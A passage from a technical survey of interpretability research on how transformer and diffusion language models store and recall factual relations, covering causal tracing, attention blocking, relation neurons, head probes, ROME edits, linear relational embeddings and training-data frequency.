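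$$\text{IE} = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h_t^{(\ell)}\ \text{restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

If "Netherlands" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise and 0.35 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.30.

On 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at this token recovered at most 6.6 points on average, and restoring only attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues also found a second site at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where attention mattered more. An effect there is unsurprising because the model produces the answer at that position.

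Restoring the clean state at "Amsterdam" also brings back the name that the noise had obscured, so a large effect does not by itself show that the model looks up the fact there. To test the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. So an early state can restore the answer only if the middle MLPs can process it. They hypothesised that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

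### Blocking attention

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves between tokens. Only attention can move it, so they blocked selected attention connections by setting their scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. They blocked each connection across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could pass through at the next.

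The test used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking attention from the recall position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the recall position before the information about the subject does, and this was also true for prompts with a different word order.

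Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's hidden state contained by applying the model's output matrix to it and taking the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject token cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This is evidence that MLPs enrich the hidden state, but the score counts associated words rather than facts. The words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

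For the last step, they checked whether the attention output at the recall position would by itself rank the model's answer first. In GPT-2, it did so at one or more layers for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. In the cases where the attention output ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's own hidden state was about 1,000, so attention was selecting the answer rather than copying the top word. In 30% of GPT-2's cases, the weights of some attention head already mapped a token of the subject to the answer. Part of the association may therefore be in the attention weights, contrary to the hypothesis that MLPs store it and attention only copies it. For some relations, a single affine map approximates the whole path from subject to object, as the next section explains.

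### Several contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue in *Summing Up the Facts* that a model often has no single step that extracts a fact. They studied Pythia-2.8B, a left-to-right model, with direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds to each word's score. This works because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs and the step from it to word scores is nearly linear. An attention head's output is a sum over earlier tokens, so they could separate what the head adds by attending to the subject from what it adds by attending to the relation.

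They found three kinds of attention heads. In subject heads, the subject's tokens account for over ten times as much of the correct answer's score as the relation's tokens do. These heads raise facts about the subject whatever the question is: "basketball" gets a boost even in "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the recall position also raise many answers of the right type. Invented numbers show how these contributions combine:

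| Contribution to the score | Netherlands | Chile | canals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Relation head | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Neither head on its own picks out the Netherlands, but their sum does, so the model can output the object of (Amsterdam, country, Netherlands) without either head representing the triple. This scheme should fail when a subject has two relations whose objects belong to the same class. For someone born in Germany who died in the United States, a subject head that raises the scores of both countries and a relation head that raises the scores of all countries would leave the two tied. The model would need a more selective mechanism, such as the relation-dependent extraction that Geva and colleagues describe.

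Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset and counted a fact as recalled if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring words. Their attributions measure only direct effects on the output, not effects that pass through other components. Still, their findings offer a partial explanation for the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce A when given B. A head that reads "Netherlands" off Amsterdam's hidden state does not help the model get from the Netherlands to Amsterdam, whereas a single triple in a knowledge graph can be queried in both directions.

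### Neurons that respond to a relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to a relation regardless of its subject. For each of 12 relations, they took prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly, added four times as many prompts for other relations, and ranked the neurons by how well their average output separated the two groups. They kept the top 3,000 for each relation, out of about 836,000 in the 7B model. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers.

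When Liu and colleagues set these neurons to zero, accuracy fell for most relations on 50 held-out facts about other entities, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The number of neurons needed to reduce accuracy varied widely by relation. Zeroing just 50 cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after zeroing 50,000.

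The held-out prompts had the same wording as the prompts used to find the neurons, so some neurons may respond to a phrase rather than a relation. But zeroing the neurons found with English prompts also lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested, which a response to English phrases alone would not explain.

Even so, these neurons do not correspond one-to-one with the relations in a graph. Zeroing the constellation neurons also lowered accuracy on questions about which continent a landmark is in, perhaps because both relations concern location. In other cases, zeroing one relation's neurons improved answers about another. Some neurons for "company CEO" also responded to companies in general, which suggests that part of the relation's signal comes from the subject's class.

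Individual facts also depend on many neurons together. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the top 1,000 neurons in the 7B model, it still recalled 103 held-out facts that it could not recall with the top 3,000 zeroed. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed to recall just 25 of these facts.

### Reading the relation from individual heads

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, instead look for the relation in what each attention head adds at the recall position. If $t$ is that position, head $h$ adds

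$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\sum_j \text{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

to the residual stream. Here $V_h(j)$ is the vector that the head computes from token $j$, $\text{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight it gives that token, and $W_{O,h}$ maps the result back into the residual stream. Because this is a sum, each token has its own share:

$$\Delta_h(t,j) = W_{O,h}\,\text{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j), \qquad \Delta_h(t) = \sum_j \Delta_h(t,j)$$

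A linear probe then predicts the relation from individual coordinates of these vectors. Popovič and Färber select the 3,000 coordinates per relation that best separate the training examples, using the same kind of ranking as Liu and colleagues.

They tested the probes on FewRel, a set of sentences labelled with Wikidata relations. In ordinary sentences, the words that express a relation may come after the object, where a left-to-right model could not yet use them. Popovič and Färber therefore first give the model the whole sentence with the entities blanked out, followed by the completed sentence up to the object, and apply the probe there. In the 5-way 5-shot setting, the probe has to distinguish five relations after training on five examples of each. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

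| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each head's contribution | 91.09% |
| Each head's contribution, passed through the MLP | 89.99% |
| Attention state as a whole | 86.79% |
| MLP state as a whole | 85.90% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token only | 64.59% |

Guessing would score 20%, so the relation is easy to read here. However, purpose-built relation classifiers exceed 97% on a harder version of the task. Probing the heads separately helped only when the probe had several examples. With one example per relation, the per-head probe scored 42.75%, compared with 58.93% for the probe on the whole attention state.

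The low score for the subject's last token suggests that most of the signal comes from other words, but the labelled subject is not always the one the heads attend to. In a sentence about the Norse sea serpent Jörmungandr, also called the World Serpent, the labelled subject is "World Serpent", but the probe's signal came mostly from "Jörmungandr".

### HeadScore and TokenScore

HeadScore and TokenScore trace a probe's prediction back to heads and words. Let $x_m$ be the $m$-th coordinate the probe uses and $W_{c,m}$ its weight for relation $c$. If the probe predicts relation $\hat{c}$, Popovič and Färber compare that relation's weights with an average of all the others:

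$$\Delta W_m = W_{\hat{c},m} - \sum_{c\neq\hat{c}} \pi_c\,W_{c,m}$$

The factors $\pi_c$ add up to 1 and give more weight to the relations that came closest to winning. The two scores are then

$$\text{HeadScore}(h) = \sum_{m\,\in\,h} \Delta W_m\,x_m, \qquad \text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m\,[\Delta_{h_m}(t,j)]_{d_m}$$

where $m \in h$ means that the coordinate belongs to head $h$, and $h_m$ and $d_m$ are the head and the dimension that coordinate $m$ comes from. Suppose a coordinate has the value 2 and $\Delta W_m$ is 1.5. It adds 3 to its head's HeadScore. If 1.6 of the 2 came from "country" and 0.4 from "Amsterdam", it adds 2.4 and 0.6 to the TokenScores of those words. In one FewRel sentence about a bridge over a river, "crosses" had a high TokenScore, but so did "bridge", which often accompanies the relation without expressing it.

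Popovič and Färber stress that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. The weights in $\Delta W$ come from a few dozen labelled examples, and the model doesn't use them to produce its answer. A head could have a high HeadScore even if removing it would not change the answer, but Popovič and Färber did not test this. Chughtai and colleagues split heads over tokens in the same way, but weight the result with the model's own output matrix, so their attributions concern the model's answer.

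### Why some relations are easier to read

When the probe had to distinguish all 16 relations, its average F1 for Llama 3.1 8B was 72.13%. This test also included sentences in which the object comes before the subject, so the larger number of relations may not be the only reason for the drop. Scores ranged from 39.76% for "part of" to 99.24% for "constellation":

| Relation | Distinct objects in Wikidata | Mean number of relations joining a pair | F1 |
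|---|---|---|---|
| constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99.24% |
| voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 90.74% |
| crosses | 15,572 | 1.09 | 89.60% |
| sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76.14% |
| follows | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 69.82% |
| mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 46.54% |
| spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.67% |
| part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 39.76% |

Probes were less precise for relations with many possible objects, which Popovič and Färber call a wide output range. They suggest that such relations are more generic and so harder for the model itself to identify in a sentence. Precision was also lower when several relations joined the same two entities. In that case, the hidden state might represent all of them in overlapping directions, which would be hard to separate with a linear probe even if the model could pick the right object.

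The third correlation is that relations whose HeadScores were concentrated in fewer heads had more precise probes. Popovič and Färber measured this concentration by ranking the heads by the size of their HeadScores and counting how many it took to reach 95% of the total. This count requires no labelled test data, so it could help identify unreliable probes.

Popovič and Färber acknowledge that these explanations are hard to separate with only 16 relations. For nearly all the relations with few objects, no other relation joins the same pairs. The second measure may also partly count inverses, since Wikidata usually records both a mother's child and the child's mother.

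Alternatively, the probe may mainly detect what kind of thing the model is about to name. Constellations and voice types are distinctive classes with few members, which would explain the correlation with output range. "Mother", "child" and "spouse" all link two people. A probe that detected only this would be right a third of the time by guessing among the three, and the scores for these relations were 41% to 48%. Testing the probe on pairs such as "place of birth" and "place of death", which have the same classes at both ends, would show how much it detects beyond class.

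Popovič and Färber also checked whether the probes relied on words characteristic of a relation. Within a sentence, a word's TokenScore correlated only weakly (0.095 for Llama 3.1 8B) with how characteristic the word was of the predicted relation, and just 5.3% of errors were consistent with strong reliance on such words. But 47.5% of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words, so these words probably contribute to many predictions.

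### When the subject can see later words

The three-step account assumes that "Amsterdam" cannot receive information from words after it. Masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, do not have this restriction because their attention works in both directions. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced facts through one such model, LLaDA-8B, in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They corrupted the prompt by masking the subject instead of adding noise, and measured each effect as the fraction of the lost probability that was recovered, so 1 means full recovery.

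In this model, the relation reaches the subject in the first layer. Restoring that layer's attention output at the subject's tokens recovered 0.24 of the lost probability, restoring the MLP outputs of the next eight layers recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation's words in the first layer, 84% of that layer's attention effect remained, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. When the subject's tokens could attend only to one another, 21% remained. Information about the answer stayed at the subject's tokens until about layer 25, then moved to the masked position over the next few layers.

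Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence in a retrieval experiment, where they used hidden states at the subject's tokens to search a collection of facts, four for each entity. When they removed what the relation's words had contributed in the first layer, the search still found the right entity every time but did no better than chance at picking the right one of its four facts. When they substituted another relation's contribution, the search shifted towards that relation.

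In a diffusion model, Amsterdam's hidden state already reflects the relation in the prompt, so a projection from it has less to separate than in a left-to-right model. In LLaDA, the process also ran in reverse when the object was visible and the subject was masked, with the lookup taking place at the object's tokens.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B, but this is not fully independent support for the role of two-way attention. Park and Jo (2026) note in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that Dream started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, and that both show some effect of attention in early layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) had already reported this effect in small Qwen models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. Restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token had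 a larger effect than restoring early attention in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but the reverse was true in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Qwen's attention at the subject cannot bring in relation words that come after it, so it may be combining the tokens of the subject's name.

Choe and colleagues' result also depends on which intervention is used. In the Qwen models, zeroing attention outputs indicated that the early layers matter, but holding early attention at its corrupted values barely reduced the effect of a restored state. Choe and colleagues conclude that the second test doesn't suppress attention properly. Meng and colleagues used the same kind of test to argue that MLPs are important.

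### What tracing leaves open about storage

Causal tracing locates activations that can restore an answer, but a stored fact has to be in the weights. Meng and colleagues tried to connect the two with ROME, a method that changes one MLP's weight matrix so that the input for a subject produces a new object. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's score is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored. Geva and colleagues cite a study by Hase and colleagues in which edits also succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified.

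ROME assumes that any linear transformation can serve as a memory that maps keys to values. On that basis, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Being able to write a fact into a matrix therefore does not show that the model stored the fact there before the edit.

The edits can also fail to carry over to related statements. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME did much worse on tests of symmetry and synonyms than on the edited statement itself. It also reports that many traces do not show the division into an early and a late site. Guo and colleagues found that editing a fact in LLaDA from subject to object barely changed accuracy on the reverse question, from 22.4% to 22.5%. Accuracy rose to 63.2% when they also edited the fact in the reverse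 direction and fitted the edit to many partly masked versions of the statement.

Tracing also cannot easily distinguish an MLP that stores facts from one that selects them from the subject's vector, as the MLPs do in the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained. Restoring the output of either kind of MLP in a corrupted run would bring the answer back. Ravfogel and colleagues told the two apart by writing new facts into the subject vectors.

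## Approximating a relation by a single linear map

A language model passes the hidden state at "Amsterdam" through many nonlinear layers before it produces the answer "Netherlands". But for some relations, a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) gives nearly the same answers as all those layers. This map is called a linear relational embedding (LRE). It resembles a labelled edge in a knowledge graph because the same map should work for every subject of the relation. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing relations as matrices around 2000. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary language models behave as if they used such maps for some relations but not for others.

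### Deriving the map from the model

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $o$ the final-layer hidden state at the recall position. For a fixed relation, the model computes $o = F(s)$, where $F$ stands for all the layers in between. Near a reference subject $s_i$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this as

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

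The matrix $J_i$ is the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every number in $o$ with respect to every number in $s$. The approximation is only good close to $s_i$, so Hernandez and colleagues average the Jacobians and the offsets over eight reference subjects:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad \text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The number $\beta$ corrects the slope, as explained below. The map is not trained on labelled objects, so it is less likely than a probe to have learned the answers itself.

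As a one-dimensional example of the averaging, suppose the model computed $f(s) = s^2$ and the references were 1 and 3. The derivative $2s$ is 2 at the first reference and 6 at the second, so the average is 4. The offsets are $1 - 2 = -1$ and $9 - 18 = -9$, so their average is −5. With $\beta = 1$, the map is therefore $4s - 5$. At $s = 2$, between the references, it predicts 3 and the true value is 4. The error is much larger for a subject unlike the references, such as $s = 5$, where the map predicts 15 and the true value is 25.

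The averaged slope was also too shallow in GPT-J. For four relations, moving from one subject to another changed the output about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as $W$ predicted. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, set once per model. For GPT-J, $\beta = 2.25$ raised the average share of answers the map reproduced from 43% to 59%.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) also puts $\beta$ inside the offset, taking the average of $F(s_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)$. The first term is the same for every subject, and $\beta$ scales the part that depends on the subject. If $\beta$ is too small, the map returns much the same object for every subject. In the example, $\beta = 2$ gives $8s - 15$, which is exactly right at $s = 5$ but predicts 1 at $s = 2$, further off than before.

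### Faithfulness and edits

Hernandez and colleagues apply the model's output matrix to the map's output and measure faithfulness as how often the resulting top word matches the model's own. They test only facts that the model gets right.

A map could match the model's answers without resembling how the model computes them, so they also invert it. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they take the final state $o'$ of a guitarist and change Davis's hidden state by

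$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. In the one-dimensional example, changing the output from 3 to 15 requires $\Delta s = 12/4 = 3$, which moves $s$ from 2 to 5. An exact inverse fails with real hidden states because, if $W$ shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, the inverse magnifies any error in that direction by the same factor. The matrix $W^{\dagger}$ is therefore a low-rank inverse that keeps only the directions to which $W$ responds most strongly, between 17 and 243 of GPT-J's 4,096.

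Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Besides 26 factual relations, the set covers common sense, word forms and social biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Later studies usually call it the LRE dataset. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, but it varied enormously:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
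|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J had answered all the tested questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the low scores. Using another layer or another set of reference examples did not fix the poor result for the CEO relation. Simpler maps, including a regression fitted to eight examples and a map that only added a constant vector, did worse than the LRE overall. Applying the LRE to the subject's input vector, before the early layers had added information to it, also did worse.

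Edits usually succeeded more often than the map's predictions did, probably because an edit uses only the difference between two outputs, so errors in the offset cancel. For selected relations, the edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's hidden state with the other subject's. This is good evidence that $W$ captures directions the model responds to. But the edit may change more than one fact, because the test does not check whether making the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar also changes its answer about where he was born.

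How well the map works also depends on the layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the prompt had no words between the athlete and the sport, the map kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the late layers at a subject's token discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word, which is "plays" in the first prompt and the sport itself in the second.

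### Inverted maps as classifiers

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the inverse to find a direction for each object of a relation, such as "located in France". They take the model's hidden states for the object, "France", from a layer before the last, run them back through $W^{\dagger}$, average the results and scale the average to length one:

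$$v_o \propto \text{mean}\big[W^{\dagger}(o - b)\big]$$

A city is assigned to the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. Sakata and colleagues later did the same for class hierarchies.

Chanin and colleagues compared these directions with a standard linear classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), and with the average hidden state of the subjects that share each object. In the table, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the top prediction.

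| Method | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, edits | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Averaging | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The accuracy advantage over the SVM on GPT-J was not reliable across random splits of the data, but the other differences from the SVM were. The choice of layer explains much of the accuracy gain on Llama 2. Chanin and colleagues took the object's vectors from layer 21 rather than the last layer, and averaged them over all the object's tokens. Using only the first token's vector from the last layer gave an accuracy of 74%, about the same as the SVM's.

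When Chanin and colleagues computed $W$ from a single example, the direction for "France" was much better if the example was a city in another country than if it was in France. Accuracy was 69% when the example had a different object from the direction and 31% when it had the same one. The reason is unclear, but they suspect that using a different object has a regularising effect.

The method needs several subjects per object because it trains on some and tests on others. It suits classes like "cities in France" but cannot handle one-to-one relations. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues left out the relation between countries and capitals, one of the most linear in the dataset.

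### One map, several relations

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether linear maps distinguish relations that a knowledge graph keeps separate, such as "country of a landmark" and "country of a dish", by applying each relation's map to the subjects of all the others. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but some reached over 70% on a different one. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree or a character trait were partly interchangeable. Other overlaps were unrelated to meaning. For example, the map from a word to its first letter worked on superlatives, probably because a superlative and its base adjective, such as "fastest" and "fast", often start with the same token.

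Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than distinct relations. This would also explain why the maps compress so well. Storing 47 full matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million did better than separately computed LREs. On held-out subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps scored 42% on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common object.

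These maps are closer to probes than to Hernandez and colleagues' LREs, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the recorded objects. Christ and colleagues' "faithfulness" also measures agreement with those objects instead of the model's answers. The overlap between relations still makes it hard to label a map with a Wikidata property, because a map that works for "country of a landmark" may be a map for countries in general.

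### Predicting linearity without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. The LRE for a country's capital was faithful 87.5% of the time, and the one for a person's father 7.5%. They argue that the difference lies mostly in the subject's hidden state rather than in the relation itself, and that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject already evokes the answer.

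To test this, they built an "entity lens", which shows what a model is ready to output about an entity before anyone asks a particular question. For a country, they put eight other countries into the prompt "{} is known for" and compute the Jacobians $J_i$ from each country's hidden state to the final state. For a new country with hidden state $s_e$, the two versions of the lens are

$$\text{contrastive: } \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(s_e - s_i) \qquad\qquad \text{noncontrastive: } \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i s_e$$

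The output matrix turns the result into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The approach adapts the Jacobian lens, but averages over one type of entity instead of many kinds of text. The contrastive version highlights what distinguishes an entity from a set of references, so for Russia it gives "vodka" and "Kremlin". But it cancels whatever the entity and the references have in common. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 to 665 when all eight references were also French speakers, while the rank in the noncontrastive version hardly changed.

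Rohweder and colleagues then ask the model the relation's question in the usual way, note its answer, and look up where the lens ranks that answer. A relation's score is the median rank on a logarithmic scale, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They did this for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, always at layer 17. Here are seven of them, with the scores converted back into ranks:

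| Relation | Subjects per object | Faithfulness | Median rank in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to native language | 30.6 | 92% | 49 |
| Landmark to continent | 189.4 | 92% | 270 |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88% | 7 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| Country to currency | 1.3 | 40% | 31,000 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7% | 5,100 |
| Company to CEO | 1.0 | 5% | 32,000 |

Across all 28 relations, the Spearman correlation between lens score and faithfulness was 0.74 for the contrastive version and 0.77 for the noncontrastive one. Controlling for the probability the model assigns to each answer in neutral contexts left the contrastive correlation at about 0.76, so common answer words do not explain it. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as all the relations about people, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

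The number of subjects that share an object matters in a different way. It is only weakly related to the lens score, and controlling for it also gave 0.76. But it helps explain which relations the lens gets wrong. Faithfulness was 24 percentage points higher than the lens predicted for the continent of a landmark, where a map has few answers to choose from and can succeed without much information about the subject. It was 38 points lower than predicted for fathers and 26 points lower for CEOs, where almost every subject has its own object. The lens is therefore most useful between these extremes. (Universities also beat the prediction, but mainly because so many of their names begin with "University".)

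### How far to trust the entity lens

The faithfulness figures are somewhat too high. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of $\beta$, then reported the combination that scored best on the same subjects. They say this follows Hernandez and colleagues, but that study used one $\beta$ for the whole model. They also score every subject in a relation, including the eight references and the eight worked examples in the prompt, which together make up 16 of the 24 countries in the capitals relation. The contrast between capitals and fathers is reliable, since Hernandez and colleagues found nearly the same figures in GPT-J. The exact correlation is less reliable, because choosing the best of 36 combinations raises the figures for small relations more than for large ones.

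A few relations can also change the correlation a lot. Two relations about US presidents have years as objects, and both at first scored 100% because the tokenizer splits off the space before a number, so the map only had to predict that space. This clearly needed correcting, and doing so raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.74.

The lens worked less well in most other models. Its contrastive version had correlations between 0.43 and 0.69 in six of them. In Qwen3 8B, the much simpler method of applying the output matrix directly to the subject's hidden state did better, at 0.79 compared with 0.66. The lens scored only 0.34 in that model with the original prompt. Rohweder and colleagues added a line break because the hidden states at the first position were unusually large, but they made this change after seeing the low score.

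The strongest support for their account comes from taking LREs apart. An LRE is the sum of a subject term, $\beta W s$, and an offset that is the same for every subject. Rohweder and colleagues kept one relation's offset and swapped in other subject terms. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and 24 athletes. The table counts correct answers:

| Relation | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens | Offset alone |
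|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

Combined with the offset for capitals, the subject term from "largest city" produced as many capitals as the original subject term. So the offset seems to select the relation, while the subject term supplies information about the country that several relations can use. This fits Christ and colleagues' finding that maps are partly interchangeable. Replacing the subject term with the entity lens also worked almost perfectly for sport, but for only 7 of the 12 capitals. A subject term from a question about currency did about as well as the lens, with 6 capitals. However, these are small samples of closely related relations. Fathers and mothers would have been a harder test, but their LREs almost never work, so they couldn't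 be used.

Rohweder and colleagues also checked whether the lens reflects what the model tends to mention. They let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the recorded object came up. Across 14 relations, this count correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the object in its top five. Their tables also allow a more direct comparison that doesn't use the lens. The rank correlation between free mentions and LRE faithfulness is about 0.70, which supports the idea that salient facts are easier to decode linearly.

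Linearity is more accurately described as depending on how prominent a relation's objects are for its subjects than as a property of the subjects alone. Capitals and currencies both belong to countries, yet their faithfulness differs by 48 points. Rohweder and colleagues build the lens without the relation, but they need the relation's answers to compute a score. The dependence on prominence holds mainly for averages. Within a single relation, the lens poorly predicted which facts the LRE would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens.

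### How often the facts appear in training text

If salient facts are more linear, they may be salient because their subject and object often appear together in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these co-occurrences for about 10,000 names and terms in the two trillion tokens used to train earlier OLMo models. They computed LREs for 24 factual relations at eight points in training, with a separate $\beta$ for each relation, and measured how often edits succeeded.

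The success of edits correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a relation reached this level early or late in training, so the length of training is unlikely to be the cause.

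Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the LREs to predict how often an object occurred in the training text. For held-out relations, these predictions were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Predictions for subject–object pairs, however, were barely better than a simple average. Individual predictions could also be far off. Princess Diana's name occurred 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

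The relation between stars and constellations shows that a model can recall facts it does not represent linearly. OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to, but only 44% of edits worked. The frequency account predicts this low linearity, because a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. It does not explain how the model recalls these facts.

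Rohweder and colleagues tested frequency as an alternative to their lens in OLMo-3-7B, and it did worse. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, and the object's own frequency at 0.57. The comparison is imperfect because they counted whole documents instead of training sequences and measured faithfulness instead of edits. The two explanations are also compatible. A model trained on many texts that mention Amsterdam and the Netherlands together would learn to make "Netherlands" prominent in Amsterdam's hidden state, and the lens would then measure this effect of frequency more directly than word counts can. In the experiment with 22 countries, the LRE found the capitals of 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. All of this evidence is correlational, and an experiment that trained models on the same facts at different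 frequencies would test the causal claim.

### Is linearity an accident of the coordinates?

Two models can give identical probabilities for every next word and still have different hidden states. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, a relation that is linear in one model is linear in every model with the same output probabilities. Under those conditions, whether a relation is linear does not depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike Park and colleagues' right angles.

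The simplest case takes a few lines. Write $f(s)$ for the final hidden state after a text $s$, and $f(sq)$ for the state after the same text followed by a question $q$. The relation is linear if $f(sq) = A f(s) + a$ for every $s$. Suppose a second model has hidden states $\tilde f$, with $f = T\tilde f$ for some invertible matrix $T$. Then

$$\tilde f(sq) = T^{-1} A\, T\, \tilde f(s) + T^{-1} a$$

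which is again a matrix times $\tilde f(s)$ plus a constant. Changing the coordinates changes the map but not the fact that one exists.

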